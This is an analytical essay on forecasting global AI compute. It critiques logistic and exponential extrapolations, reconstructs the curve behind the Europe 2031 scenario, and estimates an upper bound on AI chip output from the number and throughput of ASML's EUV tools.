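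Growth slowed sharply after 2023, which the average hides. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Extrapolating the 2023 rate for two years would have overestimated quarterly sales almost sixfold.

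The April 2025 forecast from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, did much better. Dean wrote it as a supplement to the group's *AI 2027* scenario. He multiplied a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold yearly increase in the quantity of chips to get growth of about 2.25-fold a year, rather than simply extending a line. He expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit the quantity of chips at first. He expected the supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, to become the constraint only after 2027, when growth in quantity would drop to around 1.25-fold a year.

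| End of year | Dean's forecast (H100-equivalents) | Count or projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million sold |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 52 million if the stock grows 2.6-fold a year |
| 2027 | 100 million | about 135 million at the same rate |

The forecast was about 10% below the number of chips sold by the end of 2025 but above the 12 to 16 million that were probably running, so it was too low or too high depending on whether "available" includes chips waiting for installation. Both differences are within Epoch AI's uncertainty of roughly a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The rows for 2026 and 2027 are exponential extrapolations. If growth continues near its present rate, the stock will pass 100 million a few months before Dean expected.

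He overestimated the stock at the end of 2024 and underestimated its growth in 2025, and these errors largely cancelled out after one year. He started from 8.5 million and expected the stock to roughly double. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, which implies a starting point nearer 7 million. The errors will not cancel out for much longer.

The estimated total changes as new data arrive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but its figures for the last quarter of 2025 were still incomplete for some designers. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* later put Nvidia's sales in that quarter at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total, which implies about 4.5 million from all the designers it included. The latest point in the series is therefore the least certain, and it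 also affects a fitted ceiling the most.

Dean estimated that OpenAI, the leading company, had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected growth of 3.4-fold a year, which gives 1.56 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for that date is 1.7 million. The forecast was close for one company over one year, but Epoch AI's starting figure was lower, at 386,000, so growth by its estimates was about 4.4-fold.

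The exponential forecasts were too high when a forecaster extended an unusual surge, as with OpenAI's 2018 trend or the 2023 chip boom, and too low when growth sped up, as with METR's horizons. Dean's forecast of the world stock has been close so far, probably because he built it from packaging, memory and chip efficiency rather than fitting a curve to past totals.

### Is the slowdown the start of a logistic bend?

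The drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth in sales could be the damping term of a logistic curve starting to take effect. This is possible to check. If the world stock y follows a logistic curve, the equation y′ = ky(1 − y/L) implies that yearly additions grow at the rate

k(1 − 2y/L)

On a logistic curve, the growth rate of additions falls twice as fast as the growth rate of the stock, and additions stop growing when the stock reaches half its ceiling. If growth was still undamped in 2023, when the stock was tiny, then k = ln 6 ≈ 1.79. Additions have grown at an average rate of ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 since 2024, which implies that the stock y was about 24% of its ceiling L around the middle of 2025. The stock was then between 10 and 12 million H100-equivalents, so the ceiling would be between 40 and 50 million.

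On that curve, sales would have peaked around the beginning of 2026, when the stock reached 20 to 25 million, and would now be falling, but they have kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in one quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, twice what Google's chips contributed in the last quarter of 2025. The stock will probably pass the curve's ceiling around the end of this year. The slowdown after 2023 was the end of a surge that followed ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the arrival of the H100, not the start of a logistic curve's flattening.

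A more gradual slowdown might still be under way. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

If the undamped rate k is 0.92, annual sales growth would fall from 2.5-fold to twofold when the stock reached 12% of its ceiling, and to 1.5-fold at 28%. Epoch AI's interval of 2.7 to 4.1, based on four years of data, spans roughly 25% either way. With similar precision, an analyst could barely distinguish 2.5-fold growth from twofold. By the time the difference was clear, the inflection point would be about two years away. Sales figures would give a planner only a little warning, and the size of the ceiling would still be uncertain.

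Data from the next few quarters will be more informative than another curve fitted to the old data. If growth is weak because of a gap between chip generations, it should rebound as Rubin sales enter the accounts, but if a limit is starting to constrain it, it should keep falling through the launch. Prices would help identify the cause. Chips that sell out at rising prices point to limited supply, which manufacturers have a reason to expand, while falling prices and unsold stock point to weak demand.

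Analysts would also have to check that a bend appears in more than one measure. Li finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and faster links between chips. Useful work might therefore keep growing after 8-bit operations plateau. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, a faster rate than that of the world total. That is weak evidence against a bend, because companies can concentrate chips at fewer sites even while total production slows.

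### Assuming that a trend will last as long again

When the data cannot identify a bend, a forecaster still needs a default. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In his May 2026 essay, he applied the rule to AI scaling, dating the current era from 2019. This gives a median of seven more years and a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance that the trend ends within two years. In the same essay, he ranks the sigmoid by Ge and colleagues first among his examples of misidentified bends.

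The argument assumes that an observer arrives at a random point in a trend's duration, so they are unlikely to be seeing the very end of a long trend. For example, a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is unlikely to erupt in the next hour, but one that erupted ten minutes ago well might. Forecasters have placed a bend at the present day often enough that assuming by default that the trend will continue is a useful correction.

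One of the method's several weaknesses as a forecast of compute is that the answer depends on when the trend began. If the trend is the growth in training compute since 2010, the chance that it ends within two years is 11%. If it is the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales since 2024, the chance is about 40%. Alexander himself calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary date, and the method gives no way to choose the right start date.

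The default also ignores the fact that a compute trend needs more money every year. Dean's figures for the cost of owning an H100-equivalent fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, or about 1.35-fold a year. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, spending must then rise about 1.85-fold a year. From nearly $1 trillion now, spending would reach about $3.4 trillion in two years, which is large but conceivable. After seven years it would reach about $74 trillion, more than half of today's world output. A median of seven more years at the present rate is not credible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth or chip costs fall much faster.

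Alexander would accept much of this, since he writes that the best way to predict a trend is to understand the process behind it. His essay is mainly about AI capabilities, where nobody can say why larger models keep improving or when they will stop. For compute, analysts know a good deal about prices, budgets and factories, so the default should carry less weight. He expects anyone who predicts a plateau to say which limit will bind and when. A count of chipmaking machines might meet that requirement, but a ceiling produced by curve fitting does not.

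## A logistic forecast of world AI compute: Europe 2031

Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026) forecast the world stock of AI compute for *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in a world where computing power has become a strategic resource. They use a supply-chain estimate through 2030 and a logistic curve only for 2031. They expect the stock to grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031, and they divide that total among the United States, China, Europe and the rest of the world.

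### Two versions of the same number

In an earlier version of the forecast, Juijn and colleagues started from the AI Futures Project's then-unpublished estimate of 300 GW for 2030. They used "a logistic fit" to extend it to 2031, which gave 373 GW.

The current version, dated 11 June 2026, omits the 300 GW figure and the logistic fit. Juijn and colleagues now start from the AI Futures Project's April 2025 estimate of 435 GW for 2030 and argue that growth will be somewhat slower, mainly because of bottlenecks in EUV lithography. They expect annual growth, which was historically 3.4-fold and is now about 2.2-fold, to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031.

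The result is the same, and 373 GW still appears in the text. Since 373 is 1.243 times 300, the 1.25-fold growth is probably the last step of the logistic curve, rounded. Someone who read only the current version would take the 1.25 for a separate estimate of how much the bottlenecks will limit growth.

*Europe 2031* treats the fall in annual growth from 3.4-fold to 2.2-fold as the start of the slowdown, but the size of that fall is uncertain. The 3.4-fold figure measures growth in power. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that world capacity, measured in calculations per second, has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If chips became 34 to 40% more efficient each year, power should have grown only about 2.4-fold a year. The 3.4-fold figure might be higher because it covers a different period, but if the 2023 surge in chip sales dominated that period,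 almost any later growth would look like a slowdown.

### Where the 2030 figure comes from

The forecast depends mostly on the 300 GW figure, which Juijn and colleagues did not derive themselves. It updates Dean's April 2025 forecast, which he based on limits on packaging, memory and wafers. He expected AI data centres to need 62 GW at the end of 2027, and the AI Futures Project's projection continued to 435 GW in 2030.

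The forecast for 2030 fell by 31%, from 435 to 300 GW, in little more than a year. The implied growth fell much further because the starting point rose. Dean had expected AI data centres to need 15 GW at the end of 2025 and 29 GW a year later, but Juijn and colleagues, citing Epoch AI, put capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. The April 2025 figures imply 29-fold growth from the end of 2025 to 2030, while the newer ones imply tenfold growth. The starting points may differ partly because the two estimates count different things as data-centre power.

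The cut is consistent with the AI Futures Project's other work. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They also expected growth in training compute to slow. This only indirectly supports a lower world stock of compute, which can grow at a different rate from training compute.

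The AI Futures Project has since published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, released on 9 July with a supplement on compute. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and dozens of companies then scale up slowly. Any compute figures for the 2030s depend on that agreement, so they can't confirm or replace the 300 GW, which Juijn and colleagues use as a default path with no such agreement.

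Other estimates for 2030 are lower. The consultancy Bain's *Technology Report* forecasts that the world will require up to 200 GW of compute in total, but demand may be higher or lower than what factories can supply. The energy-research firm Enverus expects AI chip production to reach 25 GW a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Even at 25 GW in every year from 2026 to 2030, production would raise the stock from 30 to only 155 GW. If Enverus counts only the chips' power, data centres would need about twice as much, and the same calculation gives 280 GW. Choosing between these estimates requires evidence about chip supply, which the logistic curve does not contain.

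### Reconstructing the ceiling

Juijn and colleagues do not publish a ceiling for their curve. The figures below are a reconstruction from three of their numbers, and the original fit may have used more points.

As in the three-reading example, the gap between 1/y and 1/L shrinks by the same factor every year. The step from 300 to 373 GW gives that factor for one year, and the step from 30 to 300 GW gives it for n years, so

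[(1/373 − 1/L) / (1/300 − 1/L)]ⁿ = (1/300 − 1/L) / (1/30 − 1/L)

The only unknown is L, which a spreadsheet can find by trial and error. The value of n is 4 if the 300 GW refers to the start of 2030 and 5 if it refers to the end.

| | 300 GW at the start of 2030 | 300 GW at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling L | about 460 GW | about 520 GW |
| Growth during 2026 | 2.1-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Inflection point | early 2029 | mid-2030 |
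| Largest addition in a calendar year | 92 GW, in 2029 | 80 GW, in 2030 |
| Share of the ceiling reached at the start of 2026 | 6.5% | 5.8% |

Growth of 2.1-fold in 2026 is close to the 2.2-fold that "Europe 2031" gives for today, which favours the start of the year as the date. But Dean's earlier figures are for the ends of years, and an update would probably follow the same convention.

The calculation is fairly stable. With the start-of-year date, changing the 373 GW by 3% either way moves the ceiling only to about 425 or 500 GW. That is far less than in the three-reading example, because 300 and 373 GW lie well past the curve's midpoint. But those two values are forecasts, and treating them as measurements makes the ceiling look more precise than it is. Only the 30 GW was observed, and at about 6% of the ceiling, real data barely constrain L.

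### Changing the 2030 figure

Suppose the estimate for 2030 had been 250 GW, or had stayed at 435 GW. A starting point and a 2030 value aren't enough to determine the three parameters of a logistic curve, so this calculation keeps the growth rate k from the 300 GW curve and lets the ceiling adjust.

| Stock in 2030 | Stock in 2031 | Ceiling, if 2030 means the start of the year | Ceiling, if it means the end |
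|---|---|---|---|
| 250 GW | 297 GW | 350 GW | 380 GW |
| 300 GW | 373 GW | 460 GW | 520 GW |
| 435 GW | 616 GW | 910 GW | 1,190 GW |

The highest 2030 value is 1.7 times the lowest, while the 2031 figure varies by a factor of 2.1 and the ceiling by a factor of about 2.6 to 3.1. The spread widens because the initial growth rate, k, is fixed. A stock that reaches 435 GW has slowed less, so the equation puts it much further from its limit.

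One could also reasonably hold the final year's growth at 1.243-fold instead of holding k fixed. The 2031 figures are then 311 GW and 541 GW, and the ceilings with the start-of-year date are about 395 and 640 GW. With 435 GW in 2030, the two ways of applying the logistic differ by 14%, far less than the difference between the results for the two 2030 values.

The world total also affects Europe's projected share, because Europe 2031 estimates European capacity separately, by adding up existing and announced data centres. It counts almost 21 GW in 2031, which is 5.6% of its world total of 373 GW. The same data centres would be 3.4% of a world total of 616 GW, or 7.1% of 297 GW. In the scenario's epilogue, Europe aims for 15% of world compute, which would be 56 GW if the world total were 373 GW but about 92 GW if it were 616 GW. A European government using the forecast to plan electricity supply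 would need to check the 2030 estimate much more closely than the curve.

### What a one-year extension risks

Juijn and colleagues used the logistic curve in the way least likely to cause problems. The table below compares their 2031 figure with those from two simpler ways of extending the reconstructed curves beyond 300 GW.

| Method for the last year | 300 GW at the start of 2030 | 300 GW at the end of 2030 |
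|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 373 GW | 373 GW |
| Add as many gigawatts as in the year before | 392 GW | 380 GW |
| Grow by the same percentage as in the year before | 433 GW | 409 GW |

The alternatives are 2 to 16% higher. An error of that size is small compared with the 31% by which the AI Futures Project cut its own 2030 figure. In the wind and solar hindcasts, the bias of simple curves grew with the horizon, which is another reason to prefer a one-year extension to a ten-year one. "Europe 2031" also compares its 2031 total with what the world's EUV machines could help produce, and its spreadsheet is public. It gives no ceiling, so most of the criticisms of logistic forecasting in the literature, which concern ceilings estimated from early data, do not apply to it.

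The last year rests on the questionable assumption that chip sales would already be past their peak. The total grows by only 73 GW, from 300 to 373 GW, compared with 92 or 80 GW the year before, so sales would have fallen unless replacements for retired chips made up the difference. A shortage of EUV machines would explain slower growth in chip output, but not a fall in output while ASML was still delivering new machines.

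Dean's slowdown to 1.25-fold a year applied to the number of chips produced each year, whereas the 1.25-fold growth in *Europe 2031* applies to the total stock. If the yearly addition in gigawatts grew 1.25-fold from 92 or 80 GW, the stock in 2031 would be 415 or 400 GW. This objection depends on the reconstructed path before 2030. If the AI Futures Project's own figure for one year earlier was above 227 GW, the addition of 73 GW is not a decline.

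### What the 2027 figures could settle

Data for 2027 will test the logistic forecast's path early, but not its ceiling. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that data-centre builders will add 43 GW that year, or 50 GW in its headline. Its authors work at SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks construction sites, and count more than 24 GW due in 2027 across 40 campuses already in an advanced stage of construction. The investor Brad Gerstner considers their forecast too aggressive and expects about 25 GW.

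The reconstructed curves for 300 GW add 59 GW in 2027 if they reach that level at the start of 2030, and 38 GW if they reach it at the end. The SemiAnalysis forecast falls between these figures, which gives some support to the early years of the Europe 2031 forecast. That support is not fully independent, because Europe 2031 used another of Patel's estimates for its EUV check. If Gerstner is right, reaching 300 GW even by the end of 2030 would require much faster building from 2028 to 2030.

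An accurate forecast for 2027 would still leave the ceiling uncertain. With the end-of-year date, the curves through 250, 300 and 435 GW add 35, 38 and 43 GW in 2027, although their ceilings run from 380 to 1,190 GW. The 8 GW difference between the lowest and highest additions is about as large as the difference between SemiAnalysis's own two figures for the year.

### Uses the forecast cannot support

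Neither 460 nor 520 GW is a reliable estimate of the level at which AI compute will saturate. Each is the value that makes a symmetric curve pass through 30, 300 and 373 GW, and moving the 2030 date by a year changes it by about 60 GW. Nobody has argued for either number from factories, electricity or demand. The reconstructed inflection dates have the same weakness, so they don't justify a supplier planning for chip orders to peak in 2029 or 2030. Even if a ceiling in gigawatts were correct, it would limit only power, and compute could keep growing if chips did more calculations per watt.

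Extending the curve to 2035 would make the forecast less reliable. The reconstructed curves give 457 to 504 GW for 2035, compared with the 373 GW figure for 2031. If the industry kept adding 73 GW a year, the stock would reach 665 GW, and if it kept growing 1.25-fold a year, it would reach 911 GW. The three methods differ by at most 16% in 2031 but by a factor of nearly two in 2035.

The logistic version also requires a collapse in the chip industry, with net additions falling from a peak of 80–92 GW to 5–14 GW in the last of those years. That could happen if demand disappeared, but *Europe 2031* doesn't argue that it will, and it attributes the slowdown to a shortage of supply.

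## Counting EUV machines to bound AI chip output

*Europe 2031* checks its 373 GW figure against the capacity of the world's EUV machines, a calculation that doesn't use a growth curve. Juijn and colleagues take the method from Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, who worked it out in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

### What an EUV tool does

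A chip factory builds chips in layers on a wafer. For each layer, it deposits a material, adds a light-sensitive coating, projects a pattern onto the coating (lithography), develops it and etches the pattern into the material beneath. A wafer can take up to six months to pass through hundreds of steps, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. A lithography machine sends light to a mask, a stencil of one layer's design, and shrinks the image onto the wafer.

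The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The smallest feature that a machine can print is

k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how widely the optics gather light, and k₁ depends on the manufacturing process. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more, while EUV machines use 13.5. With an NA of 0.33 and a k₁ of about 0.32, an EUV machine prints features about 13 nanometres across. Names such as "3 nm" are labels for generations of chipmaking and do not give the size of any feature.

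A chipmaker can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by splitting a layer over several exposures, but every extra exposure adds masks, steps and chances of error. Malik writes in *The Future Of EUV* that all processors beyond the 7 nm generation need EUV. Memory makers need it for fewer layers. Chen (2026) writes in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* that only about ten layers of a DRAM chip (ordinary working memory, which is also stacked into HBM) are too fine for a single DUV exposure. The memory maker SK hynix used EUV for four layers in one recent generation and planned five in the next.

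EUV light is hard to produce. The machine releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one three times with a laser, until the tin gives off light at the right wavelength. Mirrors then guide the light to the mask and on to the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while the machine scans a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, then the wafer shifts to the next field. ASML's specifications assume 96 fields per wafer. One EUV pass exposes every field on the wafer once.

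ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and Patel argues that it cannot quickly build many more because its specialised parts suppliers are slow to expand. Its San Diego subsidiary Cymer makes the light source, the German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, and each depends on its own suppliers. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on many planes and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. A machine costs $300 million to $400 million.

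EUV machines are easy to count because only ASML makes them. They also stay in service for a long time, since about 95% of all the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. The number of machines in any future year is therefore close to the number that exist now plus those delivered in between.

### From one gigawatt of chips to 3.5 tools

Patel estimates that filling 1 GW of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's new Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3 nm wafer goes through lithography about 70 times, 20 of them with EUV, so the 3 nm wafers alone need about 1.1 million EUV passes. He puts the total for all the wafers at roughly 2 million but does not break down the rest.

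*Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) allows a rough check on that total. The 15 passes for a 5 nm wafer are an assumption taken from its examples, and the DRAM figure of four or five layers comes from SK hynix.

| Wafers for 1 GW | Number | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm | 6,000 | about 15 | 0.09 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 4 to 5 | 0.68 to 0.85 million |
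| All | 231,000 | | 1.9 to 2.0 million |

The total agrees with his. Memory accounts for about 40% of the passes, so counting only processors would considerably understate the need for EUV tools.

The 55,000-wafer figure is harder to check. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 could instead make about 0.7 million Rubin processors, or 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 processors, each with about 2,800 watts of data-centre capacity. That is plausible, because Nvidia's previous generation needs 2,090 watts per processor for IT equipment alone. But Chiam, Xie and Wang also work at SemiAnalysis, so the check shows only that the firm's numbers are consistent with one another.

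The rest is arithmetic. A tool that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 591,000 passes a year

and 2 million passes take the work of about 3.4 tools for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Those tools cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of data centre they supply costs about $50 billion.

He estimates that chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV tools and that ASML will deliver about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030. If deliveries rise steadily between 2027 and 2030, chipmakers will add about 430 tools from 2026 through 2030, for a total of about 700. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt of annual chip output, that is enough for 200 GW of new AI chips a year.

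An output of 200 GW would need 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, and the world made about 1.4 million in 2025, by the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. The number of EUV tools would grow only about 2.5-fold by 2030. Most of the remaining increase would have to come from tools that now print other things, including phone and PC chips. Patel says AI will not get all the tools, so 200 GW is an upper limit, not his forecast.

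### Is 75 wafers an hour realistic?

ASML's specifications are much higher than 75 wafers an hour, at 160 for the NXE:3600D and 220 for its successor, the NXE:3800E. They assume favourable conditions. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML conference slides, lists a clean collector mirror and a dose (the light energy that reaches each part of the coating) of 30 millijoules per square centimetre.

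Higher doses slow the machine down. ASML's product page for an older model, the TWINSCAN NXE:3400C, lists at least 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 and at least 135 at a dose of 30, or about 21 and 27 seconds per wafer. If the time keeps rising at that rate, the same machine would slow to 75 wafers an hour at a dose of about 70. Chen suggests that chipmakers may use doses above 100 on some layers, because random variation in the light and the coating causes defects at low doses.

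Tools also lose output for reasons unrelated to dose, because some wait for wafers, some expose test wafers for research, and the oldest are slower by design. The specifications leave out these losses, so the output of real tools is a better guide.

Until early 2023, ASML published cumulative totals for wafers exposed on EUV tools and for tools shipped. According to Maas and colleagues, wafers exposed rose from 59 million to 111 million during 2022, and tools shipped rose from 127 to 181. Dividing the 52 million exposures by the average of 154 tools gives about 338,000 per tool, or 39 an hour around the clock. Chen found almost the same rate for the last quarter of that year, 904 wafers a day, or about 38 an hour. The equivalent figure for Patel's tool, after downtime, is about 68 an hour.

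His assumption of 591,000 wafers a year for every tool is therefore about 75% above the last measured average. That average is probably somewhat too low for tools in full production, because it includes machines that had shipped but were not yet running. Still, only 51 tools exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022. His rate is well within what the hardware can do, since the best machine exposed more than 2,900 wafers a day over a whole week, which would be more than a million a year.

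Output per tool has also been rising. The same ASML totals work out to about 150,000 passes per tool in 2019, less than half the 2022 figure. Over six years, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC increased its EUV tools more than tenfold and the wafers it processed on them more than 30-fold, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*. If all chipmakers had tripled their 2019 output per tool as TSMC did, the average would now be about 450,000 passes a year, still a quarter below 591,000.

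More recently, Chen estimated EUV throughput indirectly from SK hynix's March 2026 order, worth nearly 12 trillion won (about $8 billion), which he took to cover about 40 tools. He assumed that half of them would add 100,000 DRAM wafers a month, with five EUV layers each. Those 20 tools would then make 500,000 passes a month, or 833 a day each. At 80% uptime, each tool would process 43 wafers an hour, and he concluded that real throughput is below about 50 wafers an hour.

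The estimate depends heavily on the number of tools. Forty tools for $8 billion would cost $200 million each, well below the price Patel gives. At $300 million to $400 million each, the order would buy 20 to 27 tools, and the same calculation would give 65 to 87 wafers an hour. SK hynix may also have ordered more tools than it needs at first. The order is therefore compatible with 75 wafers an hour but does little to confirm or refute that figure.

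A rate of 75 wafers an hour seems a fair guess for 2030, though it would have been too high for the average tool in 2022. About 60% of the 700 tools would be machines delivered from 2026 onwards, with a specification of at least 220 wafers an hour. Patel says he ignores such improvements for simplicity. If the older tools run at 75, which is 47% of the NXE:3600D's specification, and the new ones reach the same percentage of theirs, the average becomes 92.

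### The bound as a formula

The whole calculation fits on one line:

GW of AI chips a year = tools × passes per tool × AI share ÷ passes per GW

The AI share is the fraction of all EUV passes that go to AI chips and their memory. With 700 tools, 591,000 passes per tool, an AI share of 100% and 2 million passes per GW, the calculation gives 207 GW, or about 200 GW. Each row below changes only one factor.

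| Change | GW a year |
|---|---|
| None | 207 |
| 600 tools | 177 |
| 800 tools | 237 |
| 338,000 passes per tool (the 2022 average) | 118 |
| 726,000 passes per tool (92 wafers an hour) | 254 |
| 2.8 million passes per GW | 148 |
| 1.5 million passes per GW | 276 |
| AI share of 70% | 145 |
| AI share of 30% | 62 |

The number of tools matters least. It also has the firmest basis, because most of the tools either exist or are in ASML's plans, which ASML (2026) has since raised for 2027. The AI share matters most, and the machine count doesn't determine it.

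The number of passes per GW will change with every generation of chips. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin, to carry about four times as much high-bandwidth memory, though each chip will presumably also draw more power. If the DRAM wafers per GW doubled, the total would rise to about 2.8 million passes. The total could also fall. ASML's newest machines have a higher NA, and according to Malik, Intel found that one exposure on them could replace three.

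Passes per GW would also fall if chips used more power per area of silicon. A third more power per wafer would cut the figure to 1.5 million and raise the bound from 207 to 276 GW, even though the number of wafers would not change. More efficient chips lower the bound in gigawatts while the number of calculations stays the same or rises. EUV tools limit the area of silicon, so a limit in gigawatts is reliable only if the power used per wafer is known.

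Because the factors multiply, moderate errors compound. All the unfavourable values in the table together give 22 GW a year, while all the favourable ones, with a 70% AI share, give 271 GW. Errors in the same direction on every factor are unlikely, but errors on just two can change the estimate substantially. Using half of EUV capacity for AI at the 2022 rate gives 59 GW a year, about the same as using 30% at Patel's rate. A forecast of 60 GW could therefore be right even if the assumptions about throughput and AI share were both wrong.

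### From yearly output to the installed stock

The EUV bound limits how many AI chips factories can make in a year, while logistic forecasts such as the one in *Europe 2031* describe the stock of chips in use. Converting between the two requires knowing how long chips last before owners retire them.

Suppose factories make 60 GW of AI chips every year, each chip lasts exactly five years, and the stock starts at zero. The stock reaches 60 GW after one year, 120 GW after two and 300 GW after five. It then stays at 300 GW because old chips retire as fast as new ones arrive. In general, the steady level is yearly output times chip lifetime.

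| Chip lifetime | 60 GW a year | 200 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 180 GW | 600 GW |
| 5 years | 300 GW | 1,000 GW |
| 7 years | 420 GW | 1,400 GW |

Chip lifetime therefore affects the ceiling on the stock as strongly as the number of tools does. Contracts and accounts commonly assume five years. The investor Michael Burry has argued for three years or less because better chips quickly make old ones uneconomic. Patel replies that this would hold if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, but that in a shortage an old chip is worth whatever its owner can earn with it. He reports that AI developers have signed new two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to run when spread over five years. If EUV tools do limit supply, owners have a reason to keep chips running for longer, which would raise the stock without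 additional tools.

Juijn and colleagues add up yearly output, assuming that the number of EUV tools reaches about 700 by 2031. They calculate that these tools could make 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onwards if all EUV capacity served AI, or 390 to 430 GW if half did. A rough calculation gives similar totals. If the number of tools rises steadily from 275 to 700 over six years, the average is about 490. At 3.5 tools per GW of yearly output, they would make about 840 GW in total, half of which is 420 GW.

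Their forecast of 373 GW is below the 390 to 430 GW range that they call a conservative upper bound. But the 420 GW figure counts all chips made over six years, including those that would have been retired by the end. If chips last five years, those made in 2026, about 44 GW at a 50% share, would be retired by the end of 2031, leaving about 375 GW. The forecast would then require nearly all of that capacity, with almost no margin for other shortages in the supply chain.

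### Why the bound does not give a logistic curve

With constant output, the stock grows by 60 GW every year and then stops abruptly, whereas growth on a logistic curve slows gradually. Fitting a logistic curve to the straight part therefore gives the wrong ceiling even with exact data. The true ceiling is 300 GW, but the formula that calculates a logistic ceiling from three equally spaced readings gives 240 GW for years 1 to 3, when the readings are 60, 120 and 180 GW. It gives 360 GW for years 2 to 4 and 480 GW for years 3 to 5. For any three equally spaced readings on a rising straight line, the formula gives exactly twice the middle reading, whatever the real limit is.

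Output will grow before 2030 because ASML keeps delivering tools. A more realistic path assumes the deliveries that Patel expects, a maximum of 700 tools, a constant AI share of 30% and a five-year chip life. The stock at the end of 2030 then consists of everything made since the start of 2026.

| End of year | Chips made that year | Chips retired that year | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 56 GW | (chips from before 2026) | 204 GW |
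| 2031 | 60 GW | 27 GW | 237 GW |
| 2032 | 60 GW | 33 GW | 264 GW |
| 2033 | 60 GW | 40 GW | 284 GW |
| 2034 | 60 GW | 48 GW | 296 GW |
| 2035 | 60 GW | 56 GW | 300 GW |

This path is S-shaped, since yearly growth in the stock rises until about 2030 and then declines. But growth peaks when the stock is at about two-thirds of its ceiling, rather than at half as in a logistic curve. A forecaster who identified the peak at the end of 2030 and doubled the stock at that point would predict a ceiling of 408 GW, more than a third too high.

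The date of the inflection point depends on the assumption that deliveries after 2030 only replace old tools. If ASML instead kept adding 100 tools a year and the AI share stayed at 30%, output would rise by 8.6 GW every year. The stock would grow by about five times that amount, or 43 GW a year. This scenario starts from the same tools and throughput, but the stock would have no inflection point or ceiling as long as the additions continued.

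A forecaster could still take the 300 GW as the ceiling L and use the logistic equation to estimate when growth will start to slow. If the stock started at 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 and grew 2.2-fold a year at first, it would reach its inflection point in late 2028. The path in the table has the same ceiling but reaches its inflection point about two years later, because it follows the pace of ASML's tool deliveries, which the logistic equation does not include.

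## How firm the EUV bound is

ASML has raised its plans since Patel estimated 700 EUV tools by 2030, the number that had looked safest in his calculation.

### ASML's plans since March

In March 2026 Patel said that even a very aggressive expansion would get ASML to only a little over 100 tools a year by the end of the decade. Four months later ASML announced that it would raise its 2026 capacity of about 65 low-NA tools (the standard type) by 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028. Executives and analysts on the July earnings call calculated that this would mean about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028 (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

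| Date of estimate | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | End of the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, Patel | 70 | 80 | | a little over 100 |
| July, ASML | about 65 | about 85 | about 110, under study | |
| October, ASML | | more demand than planned supply | more demand than planned supply | |

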